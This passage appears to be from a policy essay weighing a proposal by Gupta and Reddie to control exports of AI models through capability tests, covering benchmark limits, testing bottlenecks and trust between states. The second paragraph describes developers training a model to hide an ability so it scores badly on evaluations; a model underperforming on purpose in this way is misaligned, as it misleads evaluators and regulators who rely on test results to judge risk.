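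Their evidence supports part of the proposal. The small Ukrainian military models and the Chinese dataset of naval targets show that systems far below any compute threshold can have military value, but not that a test can reliably identify such systems before someone uses them. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that an existing benchmark of dangerous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, mostly measures what a model knows rather than what it can do. They also concede that developers could train models to do well on the tests, that a central testing facility could become a bottleneck, and that the choice of tests would be political.

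An exporter would want its model to score badly on a capability test, so evaluators would have to check whether the developer had trained the model to hide an ability that a customer could easily restore. A group of states would also have to agree on whose evaluators to trust. Either a French developer would have to hand its unreleased weights to an American facility, or the United States would have to accept a French result that it could not check. Members could each test the same model and compare scores, but several governments would then need copies of the weights, and a copy could be stolen from any of them.
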